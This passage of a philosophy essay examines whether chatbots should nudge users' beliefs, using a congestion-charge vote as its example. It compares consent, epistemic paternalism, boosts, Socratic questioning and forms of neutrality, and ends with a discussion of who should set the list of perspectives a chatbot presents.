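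Even if he is right, knowledge of this kind is fragile. Once Mia learns how Alicia chose the photographs, she has reason to doubt everything Alicia led her to believe, and she has no other grounds for believing it. She also couldn't tell if a dishonest successor replaced Alicia. Chatbot users are in much the same position when a company changes the model or its instructions.

The argument also requires someone who knows the answer. A chatbot might have accurate information about whether traffic fell in other cities, but it can't establish in the same way that clean air matters more than a cleaner's wages. Grundmann says that whether anyone should nudge people into knowledge is a separate question, so he doesn't challenge the third premise.

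### Consent, and interfering for someone's own good

Consent is the most direct answer to the third premise. Bovens sees little to object to when people set up nudges for themselves, or knowingly join a company that nudges its staff. A commuter who switches on a setting called "show me what I'm missing" has little reason to complain when it shows them things they had missed. The case is different when a majority elects a government that nudges everyone, including the minority who would rather not be nudged.

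To protect that minority, Bovens distinguishes between disclosing a type of influence and making each instance of it recognisable. If a government announced that it uses subliminal images without saying where, people would know the type of influence but couldn't spot any instance. He thinks a nudge is acceptable only if a watchful person could recognise each instance. If a notice says that a chatbot "may broaden your questions", users know the type. To meet Bovens's condition, they also need a way to tell when the chatbot has broadened a particular question.

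A designer who steers users' opinions without their consent has to defend epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry in order to improve that person's beliefs. The standard example is a court that keeps a defendant's past convictions from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed epistemic paternalism in 1991, and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended it in a book in 2013. Fratantonio, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, discusses nudges to belief as a weak form of it.

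The courtroom is a favourable case for withholding information to improve people's judgment. Everyone there is supposed to want the guilty convicted and the innocent acquitted, and researchers can at least try to test whether jurors make fewer mistakes when they don't hear about past convictions. The rule on withholding those convictions is also public, and both sides can argue about it before a judge. A chatbot that hides a misleading statistic about traffic could be defended on similar grounds, but there would usually be no judge to hear arguments about what it hides.

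That defence is much weaker when people disagree about values. If a chatbot plays down the cost to low-paid drivers because it gives more weight to clean air, no later measurement can show that it improved anyone's opinion. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have true answers, but even they can't point to a chatbot that both sides agree has a record of finding them. There is also a democratic objection, because the city is holding a vote to settle differences in its residents' priorities, and someone who quietly adjusts the priorities of thousands of others has far more influence than one vote gives.

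This doesn't rule out all interference on questions of value. A chatbot can encourage a man who has thought only about shops to think about night workers too, without assuming what he should conclude. This does assume that night workers matter enough to mention, which hardly anyone on either side would deny.

It also matters what the person wants. Bovens worries less about nudges that help people do what they already intend to do, such as eating better, than about nudges that go against their considered preferences. A chatbot can help the many people who would like to hear both sides but never get round to it. But if someone has read widely and decided that he has heard enough, a chatbot that keeps sending him back to the evidence is overriding his decision.

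### Teaching and questioning instead

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's case for boosts is strongest here, because a boost can't work in secret and it teaches a skill that people can use on any topic and against any persuader, including whoever taught it. Grundmann concedes that a well-meaning nudger misses the chance to make people more resistant to hostile ones. Bovens worries that people who get used to nudges may take less responsibility for themselves. He compares this to a teacher who raises her voice to get attention and has to shout louder every year. He admits that nobody has good evidence of this effect, and that nudges might equally build good habits.

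Boosts have their own problems. They take time, the people who would gain most may not want a lesson, and a lesson may not change how people search, just as the humility exercises did not. Boosts are also not perfectly neutral. Judging a source by what others have written about it may be good advice in general, but people who learn to do this will probably trust established newspapers more and new campaign groups less, which affects who gets heard.

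Koralus models his questioning assistant on a philosophy tutor. A good tutor makes sure students face the main questions about a topic, and doesn't mind if they reach a conclusion she rejects. After a term of tutorials, her students may not know what she thinks. Koralus argues that if a question makes someone change their mind, the new view is their own, because they worked out the answer.

He doesn't think influence becomes harmless when it is phrased as a question, such as "Have you seen what's most popular today?" A question respects autonomy only if it helps the person reach a view that would survive further questions, so the system has to aim at the truth in some sense and not just at the user's vote. But he also says that the tutor's own view guides which questions she explores. A tutor who favours the charge might ask the commuter five hard questions about air quality and one easy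 one about shops. The commuter would do all the thinking himself and still have been steered. Questions leave him more room to form his own view than conclusions would, but someone still needs to check which questions he gets.

### Four designs compared

The arguments so far suggest four tests for a design: whether people can see it, whether they can easily refuse it, whether it influences them through reasons, and whether they would still accept it if they knew what it did and why. The table applies these tests to four designs from the experiments.

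| Design | Visible | Easy to refuse | Works through reasons | Would survive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an unexplored perspective | Yes, but not how the bot chose it | Yes | Yes, if the user looks for an answer | Very likely |
| Hint that withholds reasons | The hint is, its purpose isn't | Yes, but the user then misses the reasons | Only after curiosity has done its work | Doubtful |
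| Silently broadened answer | No | No, because the user doesn't know about it | Yes | Likely on facts, less so on values |
| Result hidden behind a warning | Yes | One click, which many people never make | Partly | Some people would object |

The question does best because the commuter can ignore it, and if he doesn't, he has to find the answer himself. Its weakness is the choice of question, which the designer can address by showing him the list the question came from.

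The hint is harder to judge. In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto calls it an implicit boost to distinguish it from chatbots that question people directly. Yamamoto expects users to find the hint less intrusive because they think of the next question themselves.

The chatbot's hint is a nudge, not a boost in Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's sense. The chatbot doesn't tell people that it is trying to make them curious, and Yamamoto measured what they did while using it, not whether they asked better questions without it. Making people curious, as television cliffhangers do, doesn't by itself teach them critical thinking. Yamamoto also uses the word "nudge" when he introduces the version with links.

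The hinting chatbot could still have a boosting effect. Someone who sees enough hints about an unnamed opponent might start asking, without any help, who would object to a proposal. A researcher could test this by giving people the hinting chatbot for a month, then switching them to an ordinary one and counting their questions about the other side.

The hint is a fairly benign nudge, because users can get everything the chatbot held back by asking one more question. But some users won't ask, and they will learn less than if the chatbot had told them everything at the start. If the chatbot explained that it had left out the reasons to get users to ask for them, many would reasonably want the reasons right away.

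A chatbot that broadens an answer gives people more to reason with, but it should still say so. A watchful user who asked about the benefits of caffeine and reads about its risks can notice that the answer went beyond the question. When the question is neutral, the user can't tell which points the chatbot added or why. One sentence would fix this: "You asked about harm to shops, and I've included evidence of benefits too." If users like the answer less after reading that sentence, the designer has learned that some of them would have refused the broader answer.

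The hidden result shows a weakness in the disclosure test. The warnings stated their purpose, and covering the results still changed what people clicked. Bovens's remark about the dark doesn't apply, because a nudge that relies on effort can work even when people know about it. So the effect must survive disclosure, and the people affected must also accept it. The experiments didn't establish whether they would. A chatbot that hides a source without marking the omission fails every test in the table.

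### What neutrality would mean

A designer who wants to avoid steering users might try to make the chatbot neutral. That could mean giving each side equal space, giving each claim space in proportion to the evidence, or writing answers that people on every side would call fair. These aims can conflict, and which one matters most depends on the question.

Rieger and colleagues count both the shape of the Earth and the future of zoos as "debated topics". They suggest that search engines may need to show a range of viewpoints on unresolved issues and a more one-sided picture where the science is solid. Much of the research they review labels viewpoints only as for, against or neutral. They prefer labels that also record the reasons for a stance, such as protecting endangered species as a reason to support zoos.

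Suppose first that a user asks a factual question: did traffic fall in cities that introduced a congestion charge? Good data from twelve cities show that it fell in ten and stayed the same in two. If the answer gave equal space to both groups, a hurried reader might conclude that nobody knows. The answer should instead say "ten of twelve" in its first sentence, but it doesn't have to divide its words in that proportion. It can spend as long as it needs on the two exceptions, which may be the most useful part for a city that resembles them.

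Asking both sides whether the answer is fair could still improve it by revealing errors. Opponents might say that the studies counted cars only inside the charging zone and missed those that moved to the side streets. If so, the chatbot should report that and look for data on the side streets. But if either side just dislikes the figure, that is no reason to change it.

Some questions are about values, such as whether it is fair to charge a cleaner who drives to work before the buses start as much as an executive who could take the train. Evidence can show what each of them earns and when the first bus leaves, but not how much weight to give their interests. The designer therefore has nothing to base proportion on except opinion polls, and a poll showing 70 percent support for a flat charge would show the resident what her neighbours think without showing that they are right.

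Giving each side equal space can produce different answers, depending on how the designer counts the sides. Suppose people hold four positions: charge everyone the same, charge low earners less, charge only when buses are running, or charge no one. If each position gets the same space, the three that accept some kind of charge get 75 percent of the answer. If the designer divides the answer between yes and no, they get 50 percent. Both divisions are equal, but they would give the resident quite different impressions.

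The best guide is whether people on all sides judge an answer fair. The designer can ask people who hold each position whether the answer states their case as well as they would. He should show them all the same answer, because people in the experiments noticed a slant mainly when it went against them, so praise from one side proves little. Some people will call an answer unfair for mentioning their opponents at all, so he needs to ask what exactly the answer got wrong before he changes it.

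Most real questions involve both facts and values. "Should the city introduce the charge?" depends on what happens to traffic and on who ought to pay. A good answer would report the traffic evidence in proportion to its strength, then set out the positions on fairness in words their supporters accept. It should also say where the evidence ends and the value judgements begin, because a chatbot can easily present a value judgement as fact in a paragraph of statistics. For example, in "The charge would cost drivers only £5 a day", the word "only" expresses a judgement that the amount is small.

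### Who sets the list of perspectives

All of these designs depend on a list, written or not, of what an informed person should consider. Someone has to decide what belongs on that list, for example whether to include bus funding.

At present, the chatbot's maker, or a model the maker trained, usually decides which considerations go on the list. The maker can update the list quickly and cover any topic, but its omissions affect everyone who uses its product. Koralus warns that outsiders can also try to exploit centrally set criteria, as when agencies sell ways to get a client's pages into ChatGPT's answers. He also worries that if millions of people think a problem through with the same built-in model of what matters, fewer of them will discover something the model missed.

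Users could write their own lists, which would respect their autonomy and secure their consent. However, the commuter would leave out air quality, and the resident couldn't add a problem she has never heard of. Private lists would also make it hard to hold anyone to account. Koralus makes this point about personalised nudges, because when each person sees something different, people have no shared experience to argue about.

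A public body could publish one list before a vote, much as the organisers of a deliberative poll prepare briefing material, and everyone could read it and object to it. The council would be a poor choice to publish the list for the congestion charge, because it is proposing the charge. An independent election office would be better, although it would need protection from whoever appoints its staff. It also couldn't produce lists for the thousands of questions that never come to a vote.

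Koralus prefers a competitive marketplace in which communities develop their own sets of questions and users choose among them. Rival lists would expose each other's gaps, and no single provider could decide what a whole city thinks about. But he wants the systems to compete partly on how well they suit the user's personality, so the commuter may well choose the list that leaves out air quality. A local vote might also attract too little interest to support more than one provider.

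A mixed arrangement seems the most defensible for a public vote. An independent office could publish a starting list, and each campaign could add a fixed number of items but not delete any. Chatbot makers could use that list or publish their own, as long as users could see which list they were getting and change it. The motorists' group would probably add the side streets, and the bus passengers' group would add where the money goes. The commuter would have to read both items before he could cross them off.
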